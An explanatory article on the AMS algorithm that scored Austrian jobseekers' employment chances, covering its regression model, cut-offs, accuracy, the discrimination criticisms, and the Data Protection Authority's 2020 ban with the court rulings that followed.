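# The AMS algorithm dispute: Austria's Data Protection Authority and the profiling of jobseekers

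## What the AMS algorithm calculated and what the score was for

The AMS algorithm was a statistical system that estimated how likely each jobseeker in Austria was to find work and sorted jobseekers into three groups by that estimate. The country's Data Protection Authority banned it on 16 August 2020. Advisers at the public employment service had to start using the system on 1 January 2021, and the ban was to take effect that day unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. The Supreme Administrative Court set that annulment aside on 21 December 2023, and the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again on 1 September 2025, after the employment service had deleted the system.

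The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS) is a public-law body that carries out federal labour market policy by advising jobseekers, finding them jobs and paying for training. The Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), the Data Protection Authority, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The Federal Administrative Court hears appeals against the DSB's decisions. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) is Austria's highest court for administrative law.

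The system's official name was Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem, or AMAS. The idea goes back to about 2015. According to Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, unemployment was then rising faster than the budget for programmes such as training, and a debate began over how to target the money better. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of slides for training AMS staff, shows the unemployment rate rising from 6.7% in 2011 to 9.1% in 2015, and the long-term jobless rising from 20% of the unemployed in 2013 to 35% in 2017.

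According to the undisputed facts in the ruling of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the AMS worked on the concept from 2016. It hired Synthesis Forschung, a Vienna research firm, to build the model. In a reply to the digital rights group epicenter.works, the AMS (2019) said the development contract cost about €237,000 before tax. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) dates the test phase from November 2018. Compulsory use was first planned for 1 July 2020 and then for 1 January 2021.

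### From past cases to a probability

AMAS used ten inputs. Most of them were coarse, as the categories in the developer's and the AMS's documents show.

| Input | How the system recorded it |
|---|---|
| Age group | up to 29; 30 to 49; 50 and over |
| Sex | male; female |
| Citizenship | Austria; another EU state; outside the EU |
| Education | compulsory school at most; apprenticeship or middle vocational school; higher secondary school or university |
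| Health impairment | yes; no |
| Care duties | yes; no (for women only) |
| Occupational group | production; services |
| Previous career | four measures covering the past four years: share of days in work, how many of the years included an AMS case, whether any case lasted 180 days, most intensive AMS programme attended |
| Regional labour market | five types, from the ratio of people becoming unemployed to people starting jobs |
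| Length of the current AMS case | twelve points between the first day and month 48 |

A "case" here is a period of registration with the AMS. A physicist and someone with only a school-leaving certificate were in the same education category. Previous career had the strongest influence on the result. The system left out motivation, capacity for self-help, addiction, debt and housing, all of which an adviser might well consider decisive.

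Synthesis Forschung turned these entries into a probability using cases from earlier years (2015 and 2016 for the 2018 version, at roughly 1.2 million cases a year). It noted each person's traits at a given point in the case and counted the days that person then spent in work. A current jobseeker received the probability that this record implied for people with the same combination of traits. In the rulings, this probability is the "IC value", or more plainly, an "integration score".

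How exactly the record implied it is less clear, because the official accounts differ. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, the developer's method paper, describe a logistic regression. Each trait carries a coefficient, the coefficients that apply to a person add up with a constant to a number z, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In their worked example a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, steady past employment and no other drawback has z = 0.10, which gives 52%. A completed apprenticeship adds 0.28, and his chance rises to 59%. (The same equation has negative coefficients for women, older people and people with health problems, and these set off the public row.)

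Martin Kocher, then labour minister, gave parliament another explanation. Kocher (2021) wrote that AMAS based its forecasts on what had happened to earlier clients with the same combination of traits, and awarded no points for traits. He described the regression as a later analysis to show each trait's influence. On that account, the score would simply be the share of similar people who had found work, and the published equation would only be an illustration.

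The evidence favours the regression, though not conclusively. Holl and colleagues call their equation a sample, meaning a sample of the models they estimated. The fitted probabilities go into a table with one row for each of 81,000 possible combinations, and the software looks up the row that matches the jobseeker. Holl and colleagues mention observed frequencies only as a way to improve the forecast further. The shortage of data also favours the regression. By Marte-Huainigg's count, about 30,500 of the combinations had ever occurred, and only some 7,700 of them in more than ten cases. A frequency can't be calculated for a combination with no cases, and one based on four people is unreliable. The AMS also told epicenter.works that all its models came from the same method as the published one.

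However, AMS staff learned from the training slides that a person's chance depended on an "empirical comparison group" from the past, which sounds more like the minister's version. Perhaps the developers corrected the regression with frequencies where they had enough cases. The model's code might have settled the matter, but when epicenter.works asked for it, the AMS named the open-source programs that Synthesis Forschung used, including the statistics package R, and said their source code was freely available. That source code doesn't include any of the model. On either account, two people with the same entries received the same score, even if they differed in other ways.

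The published equation was one of 96. The AMS had a separate model for each combination of two forecasting targets, twelve points in a case and four populations: people with a complete four-year insurance record, young people, recent immigrants, and people with fragmented careers. It offered to document the other models in the same way, at a cost of about €4,500.

### Cut-offs and errors

The short-term target was a total of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term target was at least 180 days within 24 months. Part-time jobs counted if they carried full social insurance. The method paper and the AMS's own documents give the same cut-offs. People with a short-term probability above 66% went into the high group, those with a long-term probability below 25% went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group.

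One of Marte-Huainigg's examples is a 42-year-old electrical engineer from Salzburg. He was nine months into his case and had worked less than three quarters of the previous four years. His short-term chance was 25% and his long-term chance 36%. He was in the middle group, because only the long-term figure could put him in the low group.

Three fixed rules overrode the calculated score. Jobseekers with a firm job offer went into the high group. Everyone under 18 went into the middle group, because the law obliges them to be in education or training. Nobody under 25 could be placed in the low group, because the state guarantees them training.

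The fullest defence of the system's accuracy is in the AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter in which AMS chair Herbert Buchinger answered twenty questions from Austria's equal treatment ombud. He wrote that at least 80 of every 100 people rated high at the start of their unemployment reached the short-term target. No more than 15 of every 100 rated low reached the long-term target, contrary to the forecast.

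Holl and colleagues report that among 440,000 cases with complete records, the model rated 32% high and 4% low on the first day. An error rate of 20% in the high group therefore amounts to about 28,000 cases in which the person did not find work as predicted, and 15% in the low group to about 2,600 in which someone rated a poor prospect did find work. The low group made up 45% of the remaining cases after twelve months and 65% after two years.

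Jobseekers wrongly rated high could expect little attention and no long training course as their unemployment continued, while those wrongly rated low might lose access to a course that would have helped them.

The hit rates are less impressive than they look because they depend partly on the cut-offs. If the probabilities are sound, a cut-off of 66% means that at least about two thirds of the high group will succeed, and a cut-off of 25% means that at least about three quarters of the low group will not. The AMS said openly that it chose the cut-offs to reach the accuracy it reported, since forecasts were less reliable towards 50%, and that it preferred errors to fall in the middle group.

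Allhutter and colleagues point out that the published figures measure precision, the share of correct forecasts among the people placed in a given group. They do not measure how many people the system got right overall, and there are no figures for the middle group. The AMS answered that the middle group is a remainder for which the model makes no forecast, so no forecast can be false. That is correct as a definition, but about 64% of new cases with complete records fell into this group, and the error rates leave out anyone in it who went on to spend two years without work.

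In a pilot, advisers agreed with the computer in three cases out of four and tended to be slightly more pessimistic where they differed. Buchinger was certain that computer and adviser together gave the best results, but he offered no figures on whether the computer's forecasts or the advisers' came true more often. There was also little outside scrutiny. BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet from the ministry then responsible for labour, promised that a research institute would observe the introduction and report regularly. Two years later, Kocher told parliament that no expert review had preceded the test phase and that no evaluation was under way because the system was not in use.

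### What each group was to receive

The AMS would keep looking for jobs for everyone, whatever their score. It would use each person's group to help decide how intensively to look and what to pay for.

People in the high group would use the service zones of the local offices and get little individual support. The AMS board wanted to exclude them from longer programmes, arguing that a long course tends to prolong the unemployment of someone who would soon have found a job anyway. People in the middle group would see their advisers more often and have the best access to training.

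For the low group the AMS planned a separate offer from outside organisations, with case management and help with applications and stabilising their lives. In 2019 Buchinger described it as optional and at least twice as intensive as the support in the AMS's own advice zones. By March 2020 the new strategy required the AMS to offer it, or something more suitable, to everyone in the group. Costly measures such as subsidised employment projects and intensive courses for skilled workers were to depend on whether the adviser, or where appropriate the outside organisation, expected them to succeed. The board wanted certain wage subsidies, however, to rise as a person's chances fell. Programmes for groups that politicians had singled out, such as people over 50 and people with disabilities, would continue regardless of the score.

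The AMS favoured the middle group because it considered this more cost-effective. In its experience, as Allhutter and colleagues report it, expensive programmes did little for the job prospects of people at either end, because those at the top would have found jobs without help and few at the bottom found jobs even with it. Marte-Huainigg also explained the strategy to staff in terms of cost-effectiveness, saying that the AMS would save money on the high group and give the middle the main share of resources.

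The plan had already begun to affect the AMS's internal targets. Its 2020 target for the effectiveness of training covered only the middle group, and for the time being the AMS used the computer's classification rather than the adviser's to determine who belonged to that group.

Both sides oversimplified the question of whether people in the low group stood to gain or lose. The AMS insisted that lower chances meant more support. Under the plan, this was true of counselling but not of training or subsidised jobs, where Buchinger conceded that poor chances might rule out individual offers.

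### From score to support plan

A binding federal guideline prescribed the adviser's role. The system calculated a score for each new case, usually by the next day, and recalculated it every month. The adviser saw the short-term and long-term percentages and the resulting group. For people with complete records, the adviser also saw a short text naming traits that stood out. Staff learned that these traits were not the cause of the classification, which must have made them awkward to explain to jobseekers.

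The adviser then had to discuss the calculated chances with the jobseeker, along with the jobseeker's wishes and expectations, career so far and reasons for being unemployed. In this conversation, the adviser could also consider motivation, informal skills and personal contacts. The AMS called the score a "second opinion" that advisers should check against their own impression. Another AMS document prepared advisers for clients who would ask which traits the computer had used, or demand that the AMS delete the result.

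After the conversation, the adviser could confirm the group or enter a different one and give reasons. If the jobseeker expressly disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record this in the support agreement, the document that sets out what the AMS and the jobseeker will do. The adviser decided on the support strategy only after these steps.

Advisers could not override the fixed rules for young people and for job offers. Before moving someone down into the low group, an adviser had to wait for a "perspective check", a further round of tests and interviews. If the result contradicted the adviser's view, the result prevailed. Advisers did not need this check when the computer proposed the low group and they agreed.

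### The legal terms

The GDPR, which has applied in all EU member states since May 2018, defines profiling in Article 4(4) as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or performance at work. AMAS fits that description. The regulation permits profiling but subjects it to the same requirements as any other use of personal data.

One requirement is a legal basis. Article 6 lists the possible grounds, including consent. For a body like the AMS, the relevant ground is that it needs the data to perform a task in the public interest or exercise official authority, and EU or national law must lay down that basis. Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, including health data, unless an exception applies. It covered AMAS because the system included a yes-or-no entry for health impairment. One exception is for a substantial public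 interest, provided that a law allows the processing and contains suitable and specific safeguards for the people concerned.

Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a training course might have such an effect even though, as the AMS reminded the ombud, nobody in Austria has a legal claim to one. A decision covered by Article 22 is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A decision that uses health data also requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and suitable safeguards in both cases.

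## Whether the scoring discriminated against women, older people and people with health problems

The discrimination charge began with one equation that Holl and colleagues published as an example in October 2018. It gives the short-term chance, on the first day of a case, for someone with a complete four-year insurance record. The table lists the personal traits in the equation. The last column shows the chance for someone who differs from a young Austrian man, whose chance is 52%, only in that row's trait. The exception is the care duties row, which describes a woman because care duties lowered only women's scores.

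| Trait | Coefficient | Short-term chance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline man | 0.10 (constant) | 52% |
| Female | −0.14 | 49% |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of another EU state | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU state | −0.05 | 51% |
| Apprenticeship or middle vocational school | +0.28 | 59% |
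| Higher secondary school or university | +0.01 | 53% |

Age and health had about five times as much weight as sex, which drew most of the attention. The score of a man who turned 50 between two cases would have dropped from 49% to 35% if nothing else about him had changed. The small deduction for non-EU citizens is little evidence of how the system treated recent immigrants, because it scored them with separate models.

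The equal treatment ombud asked why the scoring took a young man as its baseline and made deductions for women and older people. The AMS answered, correctly, that the choice of baseline affects nobody's result. If the baseline had been an older person, younger people would have received a bonus. The AMS also said that, in its regressions, care duties had an effect on the job chances of unemployed women but not on those of unemployed men. It gave the ombud no figures for this.

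### What sex and care duties changed

For a woman with the baseline man's record, z is 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04, which gives a 49% chance. If she also has care duties, z falls to −0.19 and her chance to 45%. A father with the same children stays at 52%, seven percentage points higher.

The customer group doesn't change, however. All three people are below the 66% needed for the high group. They would be in the low group only if their long-term chance were under 25%, which is unlikely given their roughly even chance of 90 days' work within seven months.

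When scores are closer to the cut-off, sex alone can decide the group. Suppose each of the three had one short AMS case in the past four years. The equation adds 0.65 for this, perhaps because people with short earlier cases include seasonal workers whose employers take them back. The man now reaches 68% and goes into the high group. The woman without care duties has 65% and the mother 61%, so both stay in the middle group. The middle group had the best access to training, so in this example the classification puts the man at a disadvantage.

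The well-known deduction of 0.14 for women in the short-term equation could keep a woman out of the high group but could not put her in the low group. Placement in the low group depended on the long-term models, whose coefficients are not in the 2018 paper. The deduction is therefore weak evidence that the system would have denied women support.

Holl and colleagues report that, among new cases with complete records, 39% of men and 21% of women were in the high group, while 3% of men and 5% of women were in the low group. The coefficient for sex changes a score by about three points, so it can hardly explain most of the 18-point gap in the high group. The rest must come from differences in other traits, such as occupation and previous career. Much of the gap would probably have remained if sex had been removed from the inputs.

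The AMS told the ombud that women were underrepresented in the low group. This seems to contradict these figures, but both could be true. The low group was tiny on the first day and grew with the length of unemployment. The models gave women a bonus in long cases because these women were more likely to find a job than the baseline group. Holl and colleagues give no breakdown by sex for these later points, so the claim is hard to check.

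Interrupted careers may have mattered more than the care duties coefficient. In Vienna, 29% of new cases with fragmented careers were in the low group from the first day, compared with 4% of cases with complete records nationwide. Holl and colleagues say that people with fragmented careers typically include those returning to work after a break, many of whom are mothers.

### The critics' case

Allhutter and colleagues argue that the model turned past disadvantage into a reason for less support. If employers are reluctant to hire people over 50, fewer people over 50 find work, and the model gives the next jobseeker of that age a lower score. If he is denied a training course because of that score, his prospects get worse, and his failure to find work becomes further evidence for a low score when the model is next updated. The AMS updated the models every year, so such a loop was possible.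 No one has observed it, because the AMS never introduced the new support strategy nationwide. Allhutter and colleagues thought that advisers' corrections and other funding rules might weaken it.

The digital rights group epicenter.works raised a similar worry, asking whether people who were refused training might lose motivation. The AMS replied that it refuses nobody training but does not fund every kind, a distinction that matters little to someone who can't pay for a course.

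A second criticism is that disadvantages add up. A man with the baseline record who is over 50 and has a health impairment has a chance of 22%, and a woman in the same position 20%. The AMS answered that the model reproduced such combined effects only as far as they occurred in the labour market, where older people with health problems do have markedly worse chances. Its published equation doesn't quite support this, because it has no separate term for the combination of age and poor health. It adds the two deductions, whether or not the combination is worse in practice than their sum. Corrections based on observed frequencies might have fixed this, if the developers made them.

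The coarse categories also obscured individual ability. Allhutter and colleagues object that the model treated women as one uniform group, although employers in some sectors prefer women. The model also recorded whether a person had a health impairment, but not whether it mattered for their job. A bookkeeper and a roofer with the same knee problem received the same deduction, apart from the small difference between production and service jobs.

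In *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, an article for the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2019) wrote that the system was more likely to put a woman in a lower group than a man with the same experience and qualifications. This is true at the upper cut-off, as the example above shows, but the group just below that cut-off was better to be in than the group above it.

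### The Academy of Sciences study

The Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute for Technology Assessment carried out the most extensive outside examination with the Technical University of Vienna from August 2019 to October 2020. The Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees, commissioned it. According to the Academy's *An algorithm for the unemployed?*, the team analysed internal and published AMS documents and compared the system with similar ones abroad. The researchers included Allhutter and the other scholars who wrote the 2020 article, so the two works are not independent.

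Allhutter and Mager (2021), in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?*, summarise the forms of bias the study identified. Besides the coarse variables, they note that a model built on old data reacts poorly to sudden economic change, such as the pandemic. They also found that the system perpetuated existing inequalities. For instance, women with a migration background were in the low group far more often than men. This finding most damages the AMS's claim about women, because a favourable average for all women can hide a bad result for some of them.

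The study also found that the developers had used hardly any procedures to avoid bias, and that the system did not warn advisers of possible structural disadvantage. This fits the AMS's statement to the ombud that it had not assessed the technology's effects beforehand, apart from comparing pilot forecasts with advisers' judgements, because it did not consider the system a far-reaching change to its practice. The researchers recommended measures against discrimination, public consultation, and rights for jobseekers to see and contest their results.

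Allhutter and Mager conclude that the system treats certain groups unequally if they end up in the low group more often and therefore cannot get training or subsidised work. Their study relies on documents, which can show how the AMS meant to treat people but not how it would have treated them, so their conclusion remains conditional.

### The AMS's replies

Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, said that the system took the inequality of the labour market into account but "logically it cannot discriminate itself". In its answer to epicenter.works, the AMS accepted that prejudices in the labour market reappeared in the system, but argued that leaving them out would distort the results. Its example was a 52-year-old man who loses his job after a health crisis and can no longer work in his academic profession. Without his age and illness, the AMS said, the model would rate his chances as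 excellent, and he would hardly feel taken seriously.

This is a sound defence of the forecast. A model that ignored the man's age and illness might also have put him in the high group, where he would have received little help. But although the AMS did not cause employers' prejudices, it chose what would follow from a low score. Most other countries use profiling to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and step in sooner. In such a system, the deduction for age would have brought an older person more help, including training.

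The AMS's other argument, that lower chances brought more support, held only for counselling. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, list four kinds of support that the AMS intended largely for the middle group and no longer planned to offer generally to the low group: training by outside providers, subsidies for course fees, wage subsidies, and temporary jobs in social enterprises. The inclusion of wage subsidies is surprising because the AMS board had earlier planned to raise them for people with low chances. The extra counselling also had a second purpose. The AMS explained in a text about the system that outside organisations would look after people with low chances to free up time for the middle group and for job placement.

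In a study for the Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, Eppel and colleagues tested the AMS's belief that such programmes did too little for people with low chances. They assigned jobseekers from 2014 to 2017 to the groups they would have belonged to, then compared those who had received support with similar people who had not, for up to five years. Wage subsidies and social enterprise jobs improved employment more in the low group than in the middle group. Outside training added more percentage points in the middle group, but the low group gained more relative to what its members would have achieved without it. Course subsidies had a similar absolute effect in both groups.

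Eppel and colleagues suspect that the AMS had looked at how many participants found work after a programme. That number is always higher among people whose chances were better to begin with, and it doesn't show how many found work because of the programme.

The AMS's remaining reply was about the rules that protected particular groups. According to Kayser-Bril, Kopf said that the AMS was committed to spending half of its resources on women. But in its April 2019 letter to the ombud, the AMS said that women would continue to receive a disproportionate share of funding, though not necessarily 50%, because the minister had changed the targets. Allhutter and colleagues also report that the rule on equal funding had ended.

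Programmes for women in skilled trades and technology were also to continue. Part of the budget was reserved for older people, people with disabilities and the long-term unemployed, which would have made the restrictions much less severe for many older people with low scores.

It is uncertain how much less, because in 2019 the AMS was still discussing whether to use the scores within these programmes too. For example, it wondered whether technical training made sense for women with low chances, since it believed the training had an effect only if women then took jobs in male-dominated fields.

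Refugees had the least protection, because they were overrepresented in the low group and the minister no longer counted them as a group deserving special support. The AMS denied that this raised a question of ethnic discrimination, on the grounds that the model recorded only three broad classes of citizenship. Allhutter and colleagues reply that the separate model for people with a migration background very probably tracks ethnic origin to some degree.

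### From a biased score to unlawful treatment

Biased scores would not necessarily mean that the AMS had broken discrimination law. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2019), in *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?*, explain that bans on discrimination apply only to disadvantageous treatment. A court can examine the decision to refuse someone a course, but the bans do not cover the statistical finding behind it, even if the decision rests mainly on that finding. The two legal scholars still consider the negative rating of women objectionable in itself, even before anyone had lost support.

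Other lawyers thought discrimination law was enough. Catherine Barnard, a Cambridge law professor, told Kayser-Bril that the procedure was likely to violate Directive 2006/54, the EU's law on equal treatment of men and women at work, and that the advisers' discretion would be no defence. Miriam Kullman of the Vienna University of Economics and Business saw no way to justify the procedure. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a jobseeker's group determines how often they see an adviser and which courses they can get. Placing someone in a group is therefore arguably already a form of treatment, rather than just a finding.

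The AMS conceded to the ombud that indirect unequal treatment was possible in funding. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and the law allows this if there is a good enough justification. The AMS argued that it had one, because its governing statute requires it both to promote equal opportunities and to spend money effectively. The results of Eppel and colleagues weaken that argument considerably, at least for wage subsidies and social enterprise jobs. The unequal treatment may also have been direct, because sex was an input and could by itself move a person from one group to another.

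To establish whether the scoring discriminated, one would need to compare people who differed only in sex, age or health, using data on which group they were in after the adviser's decision, what support they were offered or refused, and how they fared afterwards. The AMS published no such data. It told the ombud in April 2019 that it had so far only categorised people and had not treated anyone on the basis of the model.

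The available figures measure how accurate the forecasts were, and they differ. Holl and colleagues report almost identical hit rates for men and women: 80% for both in the high group, and 85% for men and 84% for women in the low group. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower accuracy for a version of the model reconstructed for young adults and applied to 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna. In the test data, a third of the classifications were wrong, and only half of the people rated high found work as predicted.

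Among people who did not find enough work, the share wrongly rated high was 19 percentage points larger for women than for men. These women would have missed out on support because the model overestimated their chances, the opposite of what most critics feared. However, the test set contained only about 200 people, and Achterhold and colleagues had to substitute survey answers for some of the AMS's data. Their results also don't cover the low group, from which people under 25 were exempt.

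Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann wanted data protection law to intervene earlier. In their view, attributing a group's traits to an individual already interferes with that person's right to decide how to present themselves to others. The DSB's ban and the three court rulings on it concerned data protection law, but none decided whether AMAS discriminated.

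## The 2020 ban, its first reversal and the dispute over a legal basis

The DSB opened its inquiry into AMAS on its own initiative, so no jobseeker had to complain or show any harm. The DSB's *Datenschutzbericht 2020* (2021) records 337 new inquiries of this kind in 2020, up from 129 in 2018. The authority had 47 staff.

The order that followed on 16 August 2020 gave parliament until the end of the year to save the system by passing a law to serve as its legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court later interpreted the order to mean that the DSB had imposed the ban solely because the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis, so it refused to examine anything else about the system.

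### The DSB's two grounds

The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) summarised the DSB's reasoning in its 2023 ruling. The DSB's first ground was that no statute allowed the profiling. Under Section 1(2) of Austria's Data Protection Act, a public authority may interfere with the confidentiality of personal data only on the basis of a law, and only by the least intrusive effective method (quoted in translation in Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025, *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*). The DSB took this to require a law that is specific about the processing.

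The AMS had relied on two provisions of the Public Employment Service Act. Section 29 gives it the goal of bringing workers and jobs together, and section 31(5) requires it to work economically. The DSB objected that these provisions describe the AMS's goals and duties but don't authorise it to process any data.

The DSB also argued that profiling creates "informational added value", and that a statute must expressly refer to this. If the AMS has recorded that a woman is 52, has a bad back and has been out of work for a year, a calculated 20% chance of finding a job is a fourth piece of information about her, which she did not supply and could hardly check. In the DSB's view, permission to hold the first three facts does not allow the AMS to produce the fourth.

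The second ground was Article 22 GDPR, the rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. The DSB conceded that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision. But it considered that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside it could check compliance. It also could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the score alone.

Under the first ground, the AMS needed a new law even if its advisers questioned every score, while under the second it needed one only if the score in effect determined the decision.

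### The judgment of December 2020

The AMS appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which hears such cases in panels of one professional and two lay judges. The court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before it was to take effect.

On the first ground, the court relied mainly on section 25 of the Public Employment Service Act, which allows the AMS to process listed types of personal data where this is an essential condition for performing its statutory tasks. JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung* gives the version in force since June 2025, which differs from the one before the courts at least in how long the AMS must keep data. The list includes sex, date of birth, nationality, education, previous jobs, care duties that affect availability, and health limitations that affect work. Nine of the ten AMAS inputs have a counterpart in the list, and the tenth, the regional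 labour market, is not a fact about the person. Section 25 does not mention scores, forecasts or customer groups.

The court found this sufficient. The GDPR requires a substantial public interest for the use of health data, and the court considered a well-functioning labour market to be one. It also thought the AMS could not find people suitable work without considering their personal characteristics. It did not decide whether the AMS was exercising official authority when it advised jobseekers, because it believed that the GDPR and the Austrian act both required a sufficiently precise law and that section 25 was precise enough.

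The court did not accept that profiling made a legal difference. The DSB had never disputed that the AMS could assess people's job chances from the same data. The court reasoned that every such assessment involves weighing facts, whether a person or a program does it, and that Articles 6 and 9 GDPR do not distinguish between automated and other processing.

This comparison is fair but limited. An adviser who reads a file and concludes that someone has poor prospects has also produced new information, and nobody thinks this needs a special law. AMAS, however, would have done this for every jobseeker every month, based on what had happened to other people. It is reasonable to think that parliament should approve a change on this scale, but the wording of the GDPR gave the DSB little support for claiming that the law requires it.

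On the second ground, the court held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human involvement, and that AMAS only gave information to advisers, who made the final decision under the federal guideline. The court also disagreed with the DSB about the guidelines, holding that the Public Employment Service Act made them binding on every part of the AMS. Both may have been partly right. The guidelines bound the staff, but the AMS had written them and could presumably change them, and a jobseeker probably could not have enforced them.

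The DSB had also argued that advisers had less time for each interview and might therefore copy the score routinely. The court declined to examine this because it had to decide only whether the processing was lawful, not whether the AMS prevented its improper use. It treated careless copying as a matter for the GDPR's rules on security, and added that the DSB itself had accepted that the AMS's internal precautions were adequate.

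This is the weakest part of the judgment. The court treated copying a score as misuse of a lawful tool, but the DSB was concerned that advisers would do so routinely. An office that gives its advisers too little time to question a score can expect them to adopt it. Whether AMAS merely supported decisions depended on how advisers would use it, and the Supreme Administrative Court later set the judgment aside because the lower court had not established how they would.

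Politicians disagreed about the annulment. In a parliamentary debate in March 2021, Pöttinger (2021), a member of the conservative ÖVP, thanked God for it and accused the far-right FPÖ of having invented a data protection scandal. He noted that the test phase had begun under an FPÖ minister and hoped the AMS would soon restart the system. He also described AMAS as a way to preselect people for job placement, although the AMS later told the Supreme Administrative Court that placement did not depend on the scores. The nationwide launch never happened. The Federal Administrative Court had allowed a further appeal because no high court had yet ruled on profiling under Articles 6, 9 and 22, and the DSB filed one.

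### Whether advising jobseekers is an exercise of official authority

The DSB's best chance of succeeding on the first ground was the Austrian act, because section 1(2) is stricter than the GDPR. But the section applies only to public bodies exercising official authority, meaning the state's power to command and compel. It does not cover them when they act much as a private party would, for example when they buy goods or hand out grants.

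Before the Supreme Administrative Court, the DSB therefore argued that AMAS was part of the AMS's official work. Job placement was inseparable from unemployment insurance, it said, and so the scores would ultimately affect people's benefit claims. The AMS replied that it used the scores only to choose support, which it provided as a service and to which nobody had a legal claim. (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco attribute these positions to the wrong sides.)

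The court agreed with the AMS. It applied a test that the Constitutional Court had laid down in 1957, which depends on the legal means parliament has provided for an activity, regardless of the activity's public purpose or use of public money. When the AMS decides on unemployment benefit, it exercises official authority over people who have a legal right to that benefit. Its advice, by contrast, is open to anyone, including people who receive no benefit, and leads to a support plan that gives neither side enforceable rights.

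Austrian law also recognises an intermediate category, in which officials issue no orders but have the power to do so, for instance while they prepare a formal decision. The court ruled that advising jobseekers does not fall into this category either. Advice is closely related to decisions on benefits, but it serves to match workers with jobs and does not prepare those decisions.

The support plan was the hardest part of the AMS's work to classify as private. If the jobseeker and the AMS cannot agree on a plan, section 38c of the Public Employment Service Act requires the local office to set one unilaterally. The government's explanatory notes to the 2004 bill that introduced the section, which the court quoted, describe the plan as binding on both sides until someone changes it. Private parties do not normally deal with each other this way. However, the same notes assign the plan to the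 private side of the AMS's work, and the court pointed out that no sanction follows directly from it. To withhold benefits, the AMS must issue a separate, reasoned decision, which a court can review.

The conclusion follows well enough from Austrian doctrine, but it is less convincing from the perspective of someone who lives on unemployment benefit. The adviser works for the organisation that can stop that benefit, so the jobseeker may not feel free to decline the adviser's plan.

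Because section 1(2) did not apply, the DSB also lost its arguments about the non-binding guidelines and about the constitutional principle that the administration may act only on the basis of law. The requirement to choose the least intrusive method did not apply either. The GDPR has its own tests of necessity and proportionality, but the DSB had not disputed that the processing was proportionate.

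### Why a clearly defined task was enough

That left Articles 6 and 9 GDPR. The two sides disagreed about what the law behind a public task has to describe. The DSB thought that people must be able to tell from that law which processing will take place. It cited recital 41, one of the explanatory statements that precede the GDPR's articles, under which a legal basis should be clear, precise and foreseeable in its application.

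The court held that the law must describe the task clearly and that the processing must be necessary for that task. The text of the GDPR supports the court on this point. Under Article 6(3), the law "may" contain more specific rules, so these are optional. Under Recital 45, the GDPR does not require a specific law for each individual processing operation.

The court then applied this to AMAS. Sections 29 to 31 of the Public Employment Service Act set out the AMS's goals and principles, section 25 links a list of data to those goals and principles, and section 38c requires a support plan based on the help a person is expected to need. In the court's view, a jobseeker could tell from these provisions that the AMS might use the listed data to estimate their position in the labour market.

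The explanatory notes to section 38c support this more strongly than the court showed. According to the notes, unemployment may be temporary and need no special measures, or may call for special efforts because of a person's age, health, care duties or lack of qualifications. Parliament had therefore known since 2004 that the AMS would sort people by such traits in some way. But the notes treat these traits as reasons for more help. Section 31(3) likewise requires the AMS to intensify its services where necessary for people who have particular difficulty finding work. A jobseeker who had read both could have foreseen an assessment, but hardly one that might count against her when she asked for a training course. The court did not discuss this because the ban concerned data processing, not the support strategy.

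Health data also had to fall under an exception in Article 9. The court reasoned that the exception for a substantial public interest has the same structure as the public-task rule in Article 6, so a clear description of the task is again enough, provided the task is important enough. It had no doubt that getting people into work met that condition. It also noted that the AMS used only data on health conditions that limited a person's ability to do certain jobs.

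The court based this reading on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice did not ask whether the law named the disputed processing. That case was about search engines that link to pages containing sensitive information, and the possible justification was the public's freedom of information. It is therefore a rather weak guide to how precise a law must be before a state agency may use data about people's illnesses to predict their job prospects.

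The court found that the staff's duty of confidentiality and the detailed rules of section 25 provide the safeguards that Article 9 requires. Section 25 forbids the AMS to disclose health data to employers, limits access by role, and requires a log of every transfer of health data. These safeguards protect people against leaks, but they don't protect a jobseeker whose score is wrong, or whose health counts against her in a job where it makes no difference. But the court noted that the DSB had made no specific argument against the safeguards.

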